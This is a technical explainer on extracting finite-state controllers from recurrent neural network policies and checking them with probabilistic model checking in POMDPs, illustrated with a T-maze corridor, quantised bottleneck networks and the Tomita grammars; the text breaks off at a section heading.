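# Extracting finite-state controllers from recurrent policies to verify them in POMDPs

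## Why turn a recurrent policy into a finite-state controller before checking it?

A recurrent neural network has a memory, which is a vector of numbers carried over from one time step to the next. The network combines this vector with its new input at each step, so its output can depend on everything it has received so far. This makes recurrent networks useful for controlling agents that see only part of their surroundings, such as a robot whose camera shows the corridor ahead but not what it has passed. However, it is hard to prove anything about their behaviour, because the memory can take infinitely many values.

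One remedy is to extract a finite-state controller from the trained network and check the controller against a formal requirement. The controller is a small machine that imitates the network using a fixed number of memory values. The check uses probabilistic model checking, a field that dates back to the 1980s. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) surveys the field, whose tools take a mathematical model of a random system and a requirement, and compute the probability that the system meets the requirement. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) combined extraction and checking in one procedure. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents Lexpop, a recent successor built for environments too large for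 earlier solvers.

### What the agent sees

The standard model for such an agent is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions and a transition function T, where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. It also has a finite set Z of observations and a function O that assigns one of them to each state. The agent sees O(s) and never s itself. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017), in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis*, add the condition that two states with the same observation must offer the same actions. (Otherwise the menu of actions would give the state away.)

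In a small POMDP that is easy to solve by hand, the agent sees a cue once, at the start, which is L or R with probability 1/2 each. After the cue and after each corridor step, the corridor continues with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends at a junction, where the agent must turn to the cued side. All corridor steps look alike, and the junction looks the same after either cue.

The corridor has eight states: cue-L, corridor-L, junction-L, the same three for R, and two final states, goal and fail, which the process never leaves. The agent can only go forward until it reaches a junction, where it can turn left or right. The states corridor-L and corridor-R share the observation "corridor", and junction-L and junction-R share the observation "junction". So when the agent has to choose, it can't tell from its current observation which turn leads to the goal.

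The number of corridor steps has no upper limit. It averages nine, but about 0.5% of runs have fifty or more, and about one in 38,000 has a hundred or more. A method that checks behaviour only up to a fixed number of steps will therefore always leave some corridors out.

The example is a variant of the T-maze, which *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls a classic test of long-term recall. *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (Bakker, 2001) introduced the maze with a "road sign" at the start and a corridor of fixed length, which ranged from 5 to 70 cells across experiments. Here the length is random, which shortens the mathematics and makes the problem more typical for a verifier.

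### Two ways to store a history

A policy gives the agent a probability for each available action. In a POMDP, these probabilities may depend on the whole history of observations and actions so far, though a memoryless policy uses only the current observation. Histories grow without limit, so any policy that runs on a machine has to compress them into a memory. Recurrent policies and finite-state controllers do this differently.

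A recurrent policy keeps its memory in a hidden state h, a vector of d real numbers. It consists of two functions. The hidden-state update takes the old h and the new observation (in some versions also the last action) and returns the new h. The action rule takes h and returns a probability for each action. In the simplest architecture the update has the form

h_t = σ(W_x · x_t + W_h · h_{t−1} + b),

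as Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write it. Here x_t is the observation coded as a vector, the matrices W_x and W_h and the vector b are what training adjusts, and σ is a fixed non-linear function such as tanh. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Bakker used and which is still common, has a more elaborate update with gates that regulate what enters and leaves the memory, but it too maps one real vector to another.

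A finite-state controller replaces the real vector with one of finitely many memory nodes. It is a tuple (N, n₀, α, δ), in which

- N is the finite set of memory nodes and n₀ is the node it starts in;
- α is the action map, with α(a | n, z) the probability of action a in node n on observation z;
- δ is the memory update, with δ(n′ | n, z) the probability of moving from node n to node n′ on observation z.

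At each step the agent sees z, draws an action from α and then moves to a new node drawn from δ. Some definitions, including those of Carr and colleagues and Junges and colleagues, also let the memory update depend on the action just taken. Many controllers are deterministic. A controller with a single node is a memoryless policy.

The controller for the corridor needs two nodes, n_L and n_R, and starts in n_L. It moves to n_R when it sees the cue R, moves to n_L when it sees the cue L, and stays in its current node on any other observation. It goes forward until it sees a junction, then turns left if it is in n_L and right if it is in n_R.

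Two nodes are enough here because the action map uses both the observation and the node. If the action depended on the node alone, the corridor would need four nodes, two for going forward (one per cue) and two for turning. Hudák and colleagues choose controllers whose actions depend on both because they need fewer nodes.

A two-node controller can store one bit, and trained networks appear to need about as much. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) measured how much information recurrent imitators carried along T-maze corridors of 5 to 80 cells. With a one-bit cue, every training run that solved the task carried at least one bit the whole way. Most carried exactly one, and a few carried up to half a bit more. A network can therefore have a continuous memory but use very little of it, which is why extracting a small finite-state controller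 may work.

Junges and colleagues point out that in some POMDPs, only a policy with infinite memory attains the highest possible probability of success, so any finite controller is less likely to succeed.

### Writing the requirement down

Training usually guides a policy with a reward, a number the agent receives at each step. A verifier needs a requirement that a run either meets or fails. Such requirements are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe paths. A path is the infinite sequence of states that one run of the system passes through. Three formulas cover most of the requirements in the literature on extracted controllers.

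The first is ◇ goal, which means that the path reaches the goal at some point. The second is ¬fail U goal, where U stands for "until". It means that the path reaches the goal and avoids failure until then. Requirements of this form are called reach-avoid requirements. The third is □◇ goal, where □ means "at every point from now on". A visit to the goal must always lie ahead, so the path visits the goal infinitely often. A patrolling robot might have a requirement of this kind.

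Since the environment is random, a specification bounds the probability that such a formula holds. For example, P≥0.99(¬fail U goal) requires a probability of at least 0.99 of reaching the goal without failing first. *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2021) gives the example P≤0.1(◇ crit), which limits the probability of ever reaching a critical state to 0.1.

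In the corridor as described, the three formulas have the same probability, because a run that enters goal or fail stays there. Their probabilities can differ if the agent gets a new cue and corridor after every turn. An agent that flips a coin at each junction will then eventually reach the goal and keep reaching it, so ◇ goal and □◇ goal both hold with probability 1. But ¬fail U goal holds only with probability 1/2, the chance that the first turn is correct. A proof of the wrong formula can therefore make a useless policy look perfect, even if every later step is rigorous.

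### From a controller to a set of linear equations

Put a controller into a POMDP and no choices remain. The controller picks the actions, the environment picks the next state, and both do so with known probabilities. To describe the joint process it is enough to keep track of pairs (s, n) of an environment state and a memory node. These pairs form a Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends only on the present one, and this is the induced Markov chain. Its transition probabilities, in the form that Hudák and colleagues use, are

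P((s′, n′) | (s, n)) = δ(n′ | n, z) · Σ_a α(a | n, z) · T(s′ | s, a), with z = O(s).

The sum over the actions gives the probability that the environment moves to s′, and the factor in front is the probability that the controller moves to n′. In an example from Junges and colleagues, a controller picks an action with probability 0.5, the action leads to the state in question with probability 0.6, and the controller stays in its node with probability 0.5, so the pair has probability 0.5 · 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.15. Partial observability is no longer part of the problem, because the person checking the chain has the model and can see s, even though the agent still cannot.

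The chain is finite, with at most |S| · |N| pairs, which makes the next step possible. Katoen explains this step for reachability in *Model Checking Meets Probability*. For each state s of a finite Markov chain, let x(s) be the probability of ever reaching the set G of goal states from s. There are three cases for x(s).

1. If no path leads from s to G, then x(s) = 0.
2. If s is in G, then x(s) = 1.
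3. Otherwise x(s) is the sum, over all successors t of s, of P(t | s) · x(t).

The third case gives one linear equation for each remaining state. In matrix form, the equations are x = A·x + b, where A holds the transition probabilities among the remaining states and b holds the probabilities of moving to G in one step. The only solution is the vector of reachability probabilities. For a reach-avoid formula, the only change is that x(s) is also 0 for the states to avoid.

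Take the corridor with a memoryless policy first. Such a policy has only one thing to decide, the probability p of turning left at a junction, and p has to be the same at both junctions because they look the same. So x(junction-L) = p and x(junction-R) = 1 − p. For the corridor on the left side the equation is

x(corridor-L) = 0.9 · x(corridor-L) + 0.1 · x(junction-L).

Moving the first term across gives 0.1 · x(corridor-L) = 0.1 · p, hence x(corridor-L) = p. The cue state leads to the same two successors with the same probabilities, so x(cue-L) = p too. On the right side every value is 1 − p. The two cues are equally likely, and the overall probability of success is

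½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½.

The p cancels, so every memoryless policy succeeds with probability exactly 1/2, whether it always turns left, always turns right, or flips a fair or biased coin.

Now the two-node controller. The chain has 8 · 2 = 16 pairs on paper, but a run can only ever visit eight of them. It starts in (cue-L, n_L) or (cue-R, n_L). From the second pair the controller moves to n_R as it leaves the cue, so the run continues in (corridor-R, n_R) or (junction-R, n_R). No run enters (junction-R, n_L), where the controller would turn the wrong way. At both junctions that do occur the controller turns correctly, so x(junction-L, n_L) = x(junction-R, n_R) = 1. The corridor equation is the same as before with a 1 at the end of it,

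x(corridor-L, n_L) = 0.9 · x(corridor-L, n_L) + 0.1 · 1,

and its solution is 1. The same holds on the right, both cue pairs get 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 1 = 1, and the probability of success is ½ + ½ = 1. This covers corridors of every length at once, including the ones so long that no simulation would ever produce them.

The equations earn their keep when the answer is harder to guess. Suppose the controller's memory is slightly unreliable, so that at each corridor step it slips into the other node with probability 0.01. Write u for the probability of success from a corridor state with the correct node and v for the same with the wrong node. By symmetry u + v = 1, and the corridor equation becomes

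u = 0.99 · (0.9 · u + 0.1) + 0.01 · 0.9 · v.

This gives u = 0.108 / 0.118 ≈ 0.915. Starting from the cue, the probability of success is 0.9 · u + 0.1 ≈ 0.924. A memory that is 99% reliable at each step therefore falls well short of the specification P≥0.99(◇ goal), because errors accumulate over nine steps on average.

Expected rewards can be computed from nearly the same system of equations. The value V of a pair equals its immediate reward plus the average V of its successors. With a reward of 1 for every corridor state, V(corridor) = 1 + 0.9 · V(corridor), so V(corridor) = 10. The value from the cue is 0.9 · 10 = 9, which is the average number of corridor steps.

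The probability of a formula like □◇ goal depends on the chain's long-run behavior. With probability 1, a finite Markov chain ends up in a bottom strongly connected component, a set of states that it can never leave and in which it visits every state infinitely often. So the probability of visiting the goal infinitely often is the probability of reaching such a set that contains a goal state, which is again a reachability problem. Katoen shows that the method extends to every LTL formula. We translate the formula into an automaton that reads the path as it unfolds, add the automaton's state to each pair, and solve for reachability in the larger chain. The automaton can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula in the worst case, but it is tiny for the three formulas above.

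Solving N linear equations by elimination takes on the order of N³ steps, which is feasible for thousands of pairs but not for billions. Iterative methods and compressed representations can handle much larger chains if they have a regular structure. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with Markov chains of more than 10¹⁰ states, and they consider the general-purpose tools PRISM and Storm mature software. Lexpop passes its controllers to Storm.

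### The same construction with a network in the controller's place

We can write down the same product for a recurrent policy, using pairs (s, h) where h is a vector of d real numbers. But there are infinitely many such pairs, so a linear system with one unknown per pair has infinitely many unknowns.

Recurrent policies need this conversion because they have memory; the size of the network matters little. For a policy without memory, the tool COOL-MC builds the induced chain directly. According to *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), it starts in the initial state, queries the policy for an action in every state it can reach, and adds only the successors of that action. Even a network with a billion weights gives one action per state, and there are finitely many states.

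With memory, even a single neuron causes trouble. Suppose a network for the corridor keeps one number h, which the cue sets to 0.5 for L and −0.5 for R. Each corridor step replaces h with tanh(2h), and at the junction the agent turns left if h is positive. After the cue L, the values run 0.5, 0.762, 0.909, 0.949, 0.956 and so on, creeping up towards about 0.9575 without ever arriving. The behaviour is exactly that of the two-node controller, and yet each corridor step produces a pair (corridor-L, h) that has not occurred before. (Real computers round, so this particular sequence stops changing after a couple of dozen steps. But a network with 64 memory numbers of 32 bits each has 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible hidden states, and nothing limits in advance how many of them its runs will visit.)

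One can verify the network directly, but every method has drawbacks. One method unrolls the network for a fixed number of steps into an ordinary network with a copy of the update for each step. The unrolled network grows with the number of steps, and in the corridor it doesn't cover runs that last longer. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) prove that verification is decidable for specifications with a bounded number of steps and undecidable in general for unbounded ones, such as ◇ goal with no deadline. Their environments are also non-deterministic, whereas a POMDP is probabilistic, so they check whether every possible path satisfies the formula and don't compute the probability of satisfying it.

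Marzari and Marchesini reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. An exact check of a recurrent policy would have to enumerate every hidden state that can arise in a run, and they show that computing what share of these states leads to bad actions is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Enclosing the hidden states in boxes makes the computation easier, but the boxes also contain hidden states that no history produces, so the verifier may report violations that cannot happen.

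The remaining option is simulation, which Hudák and colleagues use to estimate the value of a network. It takes little compute and is often good enough. A thousand simulated runs of the corridor would estimate the agent's success rate to within a few percentage points. But they would most likely include no corridor of a hundred steps, so they could not distinguish a network that is always right from one that loses the cue in long corridors. Such corridors are so rare that the difference hardly matters for a requirement of P≥0.99, but it determines whether the network meets a requirement of probability 1.

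Verification requires a controller, but training a network first helps to find a good policy. Checking a given finite controller takes time polynomial in the size of the induced chain, whereas no algorithm can decide in general whether a POMDP has a policy that meets a given specification. The search therefore has to rely on methods that may fail, and training a network is a good way to search. In Bakker's T-maze experiments, a table-based learner with a single memory bit that it could switch on and off did worst of the learners compared, even though the task requires only one bit. The LSTM network, with far more memory than it needed, learned the task in all ten runs for corridors of up to 50 cells. Bakker suggests that this is probably because the LSTM can follow a gradient, a direction of improvement for its memory, which the table with its one bit cannot do.

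In the one-neuron network, an extraction would have to find two groups among the infinitely many hidden states, the positive ones and the negative ones. Because tanh(2h) has the same sign as h, the hidden state stays positive after the cue L and negative after R, however long the corridor runs. All the states in a group lead to the same turn, and no corridor step leads out of the group, so the two groups can serve as the nodes n_L and n_R. This short algebraic proof works for a single neuron. For a network whose memory holds dozens of numbers, extraction methods infer the groups from recorded runs, for instance by quantising the hidden state (rounding it to a few discrete values), and recorded runs cannot prove that the grouping is exact. Carr and colleagues accordingly say that, in their own method, model-checking guarantees for the controller do not directly carry over to the network.

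## How does a quantised bottleneck turn a recurrent network into a finite machine?

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) points out that a recurrent network on a real computer is already a finite machine, though an enormous one, so the aim of extraction is a compact description of what the network has learned. Researchers have looked for such descriptions since the early 1990s by grouping hidden states recorded from trained networks.

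### Automata from networks that read strings

In the early work, researchers trained networks to classify strings rather than to act as policies. Each network learned to read a string of 0s and 1s and accept or reject it according to a fixed rule, such as "no three 0s in a row". The strings that satisfy such a rule form a regular language, which means that a finite automaton can recognise them. The automaton has finitely many states, updates its state at each symbol, and accepts or rejects the string according to its final state. Every regular language has a unique smallest automaton, so researchers can check an extracted automaton against the correct one.

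In 1993 Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, in *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*, plotted the hidden states of small networks, with four or five hidden units, as the networks read their training strings. The points formed clusters, and each new symbol moved the network from one cluster to another, much as an automaton changes state. The researchers found the clusters with k-means, which divides points into k groups around k centres, and chose a generous k, such as 20. To find each transition, they set the hidden units to a cluster's centre, fed in a 0 or a 1, and found the centre closest to the resulting state. A standard reduction algorithm then merged the redundant states. The resulting automaton was equivalent to the smallest one for the language.

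Such methods assume that the hidden states of a trained network fall into well-formed groups that match the states of the smallest automaton. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) calls this assumption the "clustering hypothesis". Where the match is imperfect, two hidden states from the same group can move to different groups on the same symbol, which gives the extracted automaton two successors for that state and symbol instead of one.

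Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a grid instead of clusters. They divided the range of each of the N hidden units into q equal intervals, which gives q^N cells. Starting from the initial hidden state, their algorithm feeds in every possible symbol and records which cell the network enters. A new cell becomes a new state of the automaton, while a previously visited cell only adds a transition. The first hidden state to enter a cell represents all later ones in that cell. The search ends when it finds no new cells, usually after visiting a small part of the grid.

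Omlin and Giles tried grids from q = 2 to q = 10 and recommended the smallest automaton that classified every training string correctly. In one experiment they trained 25 networks on 1,000 strings from the language of a random ten-state automaton. On test strings of 1,000 symbols, the networks misclassified 4.59% on average, and the smallest consistent automata 0.02%. This is a good result for learning the language but a problem for verifying the network, because an automaton that makes so many fewer errors than its network cannot be a faithful copy of it.

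The grid also becomes unmanageable in larger networks. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) notes that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of hidden units, while k-means is less sensitive to the number of units. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) tested the grid method with only two intervals per unit on networks of 50 to 500 gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM). No search finished within the 50 seconds allowed. On some of the 50-unit networks, the search had by then created about 4,500 states for a language whose smallest automaton has five.

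When Zeng and colleagues fed their networks strings much longer than the training strings, small errors in the hidden state grew from step to step. The clusters of hidden states began to merge, and in 14 of 15 networks they eventually became indistinguishable. Rounding the hidden state at every step prevents errors from accumulating, but adding this step to a trained network reduced its accuracy on its own training strings from 100% to 85%, because the rounding thresholds did not match the positions of the clusters. They therefore trained new networks with rounding from the start. This took about 30% more passes through the data, and the resulting networks were stable on strings of any length. The one that learned "no three 0s in a row" used six distinct memory values, which reduced to the correct four states.

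### A discrete layer for a network that is already trained

By the mid-1990s, researchers could quantise the memory during training or afterwards. Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, objected to quantising afterwards because the learning doesn't account for the later quantisation. Quantising during training avoids this problem but makes training harder. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, could not train a high-performing network with discrete memory from scratch for Atari games, though ordinary recurrent networks learned to play them.

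They solved this by taking an ordinary trained network, learning where to round its hidden states, and putting the rounding inside the recurrent loop. They also moved from strings to policies, which output actions and may take images as observations.

The modified network is exactly a finite machine because the rounding happens inside the loop. Each step receives only the rounded memory, so the next memory value depends only on the current one and the rounded observation. If we instead group the hidden states from outside, the network goes on using the exact vectors, and two vectors from one group may lead to different groups later. The modified network may not behave like the original. Koul and colleagues call it a Moore machine network, after the Moore machine, a finite-state machine in which each state has an output. In controller terms, a Moore machine is a deterministic controller whose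 action depends only on the memory node.

Koul and colleagues first run the trained network in its environment and at each step record the hidden state h_t and the observation features f_t, which the network's first layers compute from the raw observation. To make the recordings more varied for the Atari games, they let the network play for a random number of steps and then make it choose a random action 30% of the time.

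Next they train two quantised bottleneck networks, one on the recorded hidden states and one on the features. Each is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a vector and then tries to rebuild it:

b(x) = D(quantize(E(x))).

The encoder E turns the vector x into B numbers between −1 and 1. The function "quantize" rounds each number to −1, 0 or 1. The rounded numbers form the code of x, from which the decoder D rebuilds the vector. Training adjusts E and D to make the rebuilt vector b(x) as close to x as possible. Because a QBN learns from each recorded vector separately rather than from sequences, it trained far faster than the recurrent network in the small test environments. If the environment has finitely many observations, as in a POMDP, the features need no QBN, and Carr and colleagues leave it out.

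The one-neuron corridor network needs only a single bottleneck unit. Suppose that its hidden state h starts at 0, that the encoder maps every h above about 0.27 to +1, every h below −0.27 to −1, and the values between to 0, and that the decoder maps these codes to 0.9, −0.9 and 0. After the cue L, h is 0.5, which is encoded as +1 and decoded as 0.9. The corridor step, which replaces h with tanh(2h), then gives tanh(1.8) ≈ 0.947, which is again encoded as +1. Every further corridor step therefore gives the same value, whereas without the bottleneck h kept increasing. Decoding 0.5 as 0.9 is quite inaccurate, but it doesn't affect the turn because the sign is right.

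### How to train through a rounding step

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how the error would change if each weight changed slightly and shifts the weights in the direction that reduces it. Rounding blocks this because the rounding function's slope is zero except at its jumps, where it is undefined, so the encoder receives no training signal. Suppose a bottleneck unit has the value 0.40, which rounds to 0, and the reconstruction would be better if it rounded to 1. Raising the value to 0.41 changes nothing, because it still rounds to 0.

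The straight-through estimator works around this by changing only the backward pass. The unit still rounds as usual in the forward pass, but the gradient is computed as if rounding had slope 1, as Koul and colleagues also show on their conference poster. Training can then increase the unit's value from 0.40, and after enough steps it passes 0.5 and the output jumps to 1.

Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, named the estimator and credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They call the estimator clearly biased. Its estimate has the right sign with a single layer of rounded units, but not necessarily with several layers. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993), in *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks*, had already trained their rounded networks with a similar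 "pseudo gradient", which replaces the slope of the threshold with the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve. They suggested using this rule for other networks with hard thresholds too. Bengio, Léonard and Courville tried a similar variant and got better results without the extra slope.

The straight-through estimator alone does not make a three-level unit easy to train. If the unit computes its value with tanh, the slope near zero is close to 1, so almost any error pushes a unit away from zero, and the level 0 is hard to hold. Koul and colleagues therefore use

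φ(x) = 1.5 · tanh(x) + 0.5 · tanh(−3x).

At x = 0 the two terms have slopes of 1.5 and −1.5, so the slope of φ is zero. Near zero φ behaves like 4x³, so an input of 0.2 gives about 0.03, whereas tanh gives about 0.20. For large x the two terms approach 1.5 and −0.5, so φ approaches 1, and for large negative x it approaches −1. The curve therefore has three flat stretches, one for each level. Inputs between roughly −0.8 and 0.8 round to 0 (for tanh the range would be −0.55 to 0.55). Since the backward signal is multiplied by the slope of φ, a unit near zero moves away only if many errors push it in the same direction.

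### Insertion and fine-tuning

The two trained QBNs replace the connections that carried the features and the hidden state in the recurrent network. Koul and colleagues compare them to noisy wires. If the reconstruction were perfect, the network would behave exactly as before. In practice small errors remain, and they can build up over a run because the hidden state passes through its QBN at every step. In most of the tests with known answers, the modified network still scored within two percentage points of the original immediately after insertion.

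Where the modified network did not perform as well as the original, fine-tuning could help. Koul and colleagues train the modified network further on recorded runs of the original, to match the original's whole probability distribution over actions. They found this much more stable than training it to pick the same action. The distribution carries more information than the preferred action, which is the same whether the original turns left with probability 0.51 or 0.99, even though the original is nearly indifferent in the first case.

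According to the documentation of their code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Moore Machine Networks (MMN)*, the program inserts the hidden-state QBN into the network after each round of training, runs the resulting network in the environment, and keeps the QBN that performs best. Because the program selects by reward at this stage, it would prefer a QBN that copies the network less exactly but earns more.

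### From codes to a table

A bottleneck of B units with three levels each has 3^B possible codes, which is 81 for four units, 6,561 for eight and about 43 million for sixteen. Koul and colleagues used 64 units for some Atari games, which gives about 3 · 10³⁰ codes. If the controller needed a node for every code, the induced Markov chain would be too large to build.

A code becomes a node only if some run produces it, so a recording of 10,000 steps can contain at most 10,000 codes. It usually contains far fewer, because the hidden states of a trained network occupy a small part of the space and similar vectors tend to share a code. In the string-reading tests with sixteen units, no network used more than 518 of its 43 million possible codes. Hudák and colleagues still regard the exponential growth in possible codes as a weakness of the design, along with its biased gradients and lack of random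 memory updates. Their alternative uses a Gumbel-softmax layer that chooses among a fixed number of nodes.

To build the machine, Koul and colleagues run the modified network and record the old memory code, observation code, new memory code and action at each step. They make a table with a row for each of the p distinct memory codes and a column for each of the q distinct observation codes. Each recorded step fills one cell with the new memory code, which is the machine's next node. Carr and colleagues add the agent's last action to the columns. They also keep the action probabilities, which they read from the network's output layer for every node and observation, so their controller can randomise its actions, whereas a Moore machine has one fixed action per node.

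Many cells may remain empty. For the Atari game Pong, one of the recorded machines had 380 nodes and 374 observation codes, which makes 142,120 cells, and a recording of 10,000 steps would leave more than nine in ten of them blank. The corridor network shows the same thing on a small scale. Its table, with a dash for every transition that no run contains, is

| Node | Sees cue L | Sees cue R | Sees corridor |
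|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | +1 | −1 | – |
| +1 | – | – | +1 |
| −1 | – | – | −1 |

The junction needs no column here because the memory no longer matters after the turn. The blanks are harmless in this POMDP because every run begins with a cue and no other cue follows. In general, a blank can mean either that the transition is impossible or that it is rare and the recording was too short to include it. Model checking requires distinguishing these cases, because if the induced chain can reach a state-node pair whose next node is blank, the equations for the probability of success are missing a term.

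One way to fill a blank in the transition table is to decode the node into a hidden state, feed that state and the observation to the modified network, and encode the result. Zeng and colleagues computed their transitions this way, starting from the cluster centres. If encoding produces a new code, that code gets its own row in the table. There are only 3^B codes, so the process must end, but for large B it may take unreasonably long.

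### Merging the nodes

The recorded machine usually has more nodes than it needs, because a network can use several codes for the same memory. Minimisation merges nodes that lead to the same actions whatever observations follow. If the table has no blanks, the method starts by grouping nodes that have the same action. It then splits any group in which two nodes move to different groups on the same observation, and repeats this until no group needs splitting. Each final group becomes a single node. The smaller machine takes the same actions as the larger one on every possible sequence of observations. Koul and colleagues also merge observations whose columns in the table are identical, which leaves the behaviour unchanged too.

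Minimisation is harder when the table has blanks. According to *Effective Reductions of Mealy Machines* (2022), minimising a Mealy machine, whose output may depend on the input as well as the state, is efficient if the machine is complete but NP-complete if it is incomplete, so no fast method for all cases is known. A machine reduced from an incomplete table is also guaranteed to match the original only where the table has an entry. Elsewhere, it does whatever allowed the states to be merged. Koul and colleagues use an algorithm for incomplete machines that Paull and Unger published in 1959.

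The three-node corridor table can be reduced in two ways. The start node shares no filled entries with +1, so the two can merge, which gives the two-node controller from the corridor example, starting in n_L. The start node can also merge with −1, which gives a controller that starts in n_R. Both controllers always turn correctly after a cue. They differ only if the agent reaches a junction without having seen a cue, when the first turns left and the second turns right. The network also turns right in this case, because h = 0 is not positive. If we fill in the blank entries by running the network, the start node is equivalent to −1, so only the second reduction remains.

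For verification, then, it is safer to fill the blanks before merging states. Merging is optional. It makes the induced chain smaller and the machine easier to read, but *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020) argues that it can hide how a policy works by combining states that mean different things.

### Tests with a known answer

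Koul and colleagues tested the method on problems whose smallest correct machine is known. In their Mode Counter environments, the world is in one of four modes, and the agent must choose the action that matches the current mode at every step. Each mode lasts a set number of steps before the next begins. The agent sees only a number between 0 and 1, which indicates the mode at certain steps and is noise at all others.

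They used three versions, which need different kinds of memory:

- In Amnesia each mode lasts one step and the observation always reveals it, so a policy needs no memory.
- In Blind the observation is always noise but the order of the modes is fixed, so a policy has to count steps.
- In Tracker a mode can last several steps and the observation reveals it only at the first of them. A policy has to remember the mode and also count, in order to know when to look again.

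The policy network had eight GRU units and learned by imitating the optimal policy, which it matched on all the imitation data. Each of the two QBNs had four or eight units, which gave four settings per environment and twelve in all.

In eleven of the twelve, the minimised machine was the correct one, with four nodes for Amnesia and ten each for Blind and Tracker. Amnesia needs four nodes even though it needs no memory, because a Moore machine must have a separate node for each action. Before minimisation, the Amnesia machines had six or seven nodes, the Blind machines 12 to 15, and the Tracker machines 23 to 91. The paper lists 5 for one of the Blind machines, which must be a misprint, since minimisation cannot turn five nodes into ten. The code's documentation on Ecosyste.ms gives 15.

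Fine-tuning raised the score from 78% to 100% in one Blind setting. It did not help in the twelfth setting, Tracker with four units in each QBN, where the modified network stayed at 98% and the minimised machine had 50 nodes instead of ten. Performance was perfect with either QBN alone, so Koul and colleagues attribute the problem to the combined error of the two. Four memory units were enough to give the correct ten nodes when the observation QBN had eight units.

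The 50 nodes show how a small error can make a machine much too large. Minimisation merges two nodes only if they give the same outputs for every future sequence of inputs. One wrong transition is enough to keep two nodes separate when they should be merged, and every node that leads to them may then have to stay separate too. So a 2% loss in score came with a machine five times too large. An unexpectedly large machine is a warning sign, but it can be recognised only when the right size is known.

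The other test used the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of rules for strings of 0s and 1s. Koul and colleagues treated each as an environment with two actions, accept and reject, and trained networks of ten GRU units on strings of 1 to 50 symbols. The symbols are discrete, so only the hidden state needed a QBN, which had 8 or 16 units. The table gives the number of nodes for both QBN sizes.

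| Grammar | Accepted strings | Before minimisation (8 / 16 units) | After minimisation (8 / 16 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 13 / 28 | 2 / 2 |
| 2 | "10" repeated | 13 / 14 | 3 / 3 |
| 3 | no odd run of 0s after an odd run of 1s | 34 / 39 | 5 / 5 |
| 4 | no "000" | 17 / 18 | 4 / 4 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and of 1s | 192 / 316 | 115 / 4 |
| 6 | 1s minus 0s divisible by 3 | 100 / 518 | 12 / 11 |
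| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s | 25 / 107 | 5 / 5 |

For grammars 1 to 4 and 7, both sizes gave the known smallest automaton and 100% accuracy. Koul and colleagues name grammar 6 as the only exception, but their results also show a failure on grammar 5 with eight units, where accuracy was 96% and 115 nodes remained instead of four. The original network had classified all the grammar 5 test strings correctly, so the QBN caused this failure, and doubling its size fixed it.

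A machine with three nodes can recognise Grammar 6, because it only has to track the difference between the numbers of 1s and 0s modulo 3. The extracted machines had 12 and 11 nodes, with accuracies of 98% and 99%. But the network itself was right on only 99% of the test strings, and a faithful copy has to reproduce its mistakes, which may need extra nodes. We therefore can't tell from the accuracies how many of the surplus nodes come from the network and how many from the quantisation.

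The structure of these two grammars probably explains the trouble. In both, every symbol changes the automaton's state, and two runs in different states never reach the same state again, so a single error makes the count wrong for the rest of the string. In grammar 4, by contrast, the next 1 resets the count of consecutive 0s.

The exact matches are much stronger evidence that the machines are correct than that the networks are. A machine identical to the smallest automaton is correct on strings of any length. Each network's accuracy was measured on 100 test strings of at most 50 symbols, and a network that is wrong on 1% of such strings would make no errors on that test more than a third of the time. The test provides even weaker evidence about longer strings. Zeng and colleagues also extracted correct automata from networks with a different architecture, and most of those networks failed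 once the strings were long enough.

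## How are extraction and model checking combined in one loop?

Koul and colleagues could compare their extracted machines with known answers. For most POMDPs, nobody knows the right controller in advance, so the extracted controller is checked against the specification instead, and the first attempt often fails. Steven Carr, Nils Jansen, Ufuk Topcu and several co-authors built a loop that uses each failed check to choose the next change. Each round has five steps.

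1. Compute a policy for an easier version of the problem in which the agent sees the state, record some of its runs, and train a recurrent network to imitate the recorded actions from the observations alone.
2. Extract a finite-state controller from the network.
3. Build the induced Markov chain and use the model checkers PRISM or Storm to compute the probability of meeting the specification from every pair of environment state and memory node.
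4. Stop if the controller meets the specification. Otherwise, collect the pairs from which the probability is too low.
5. Measure how random the controller's actions are at those pairs. If they are nearly deterministic, extract a new controller with more memory. If they are close to random, train the network on new data first.

### From hand-designed to extracted memory

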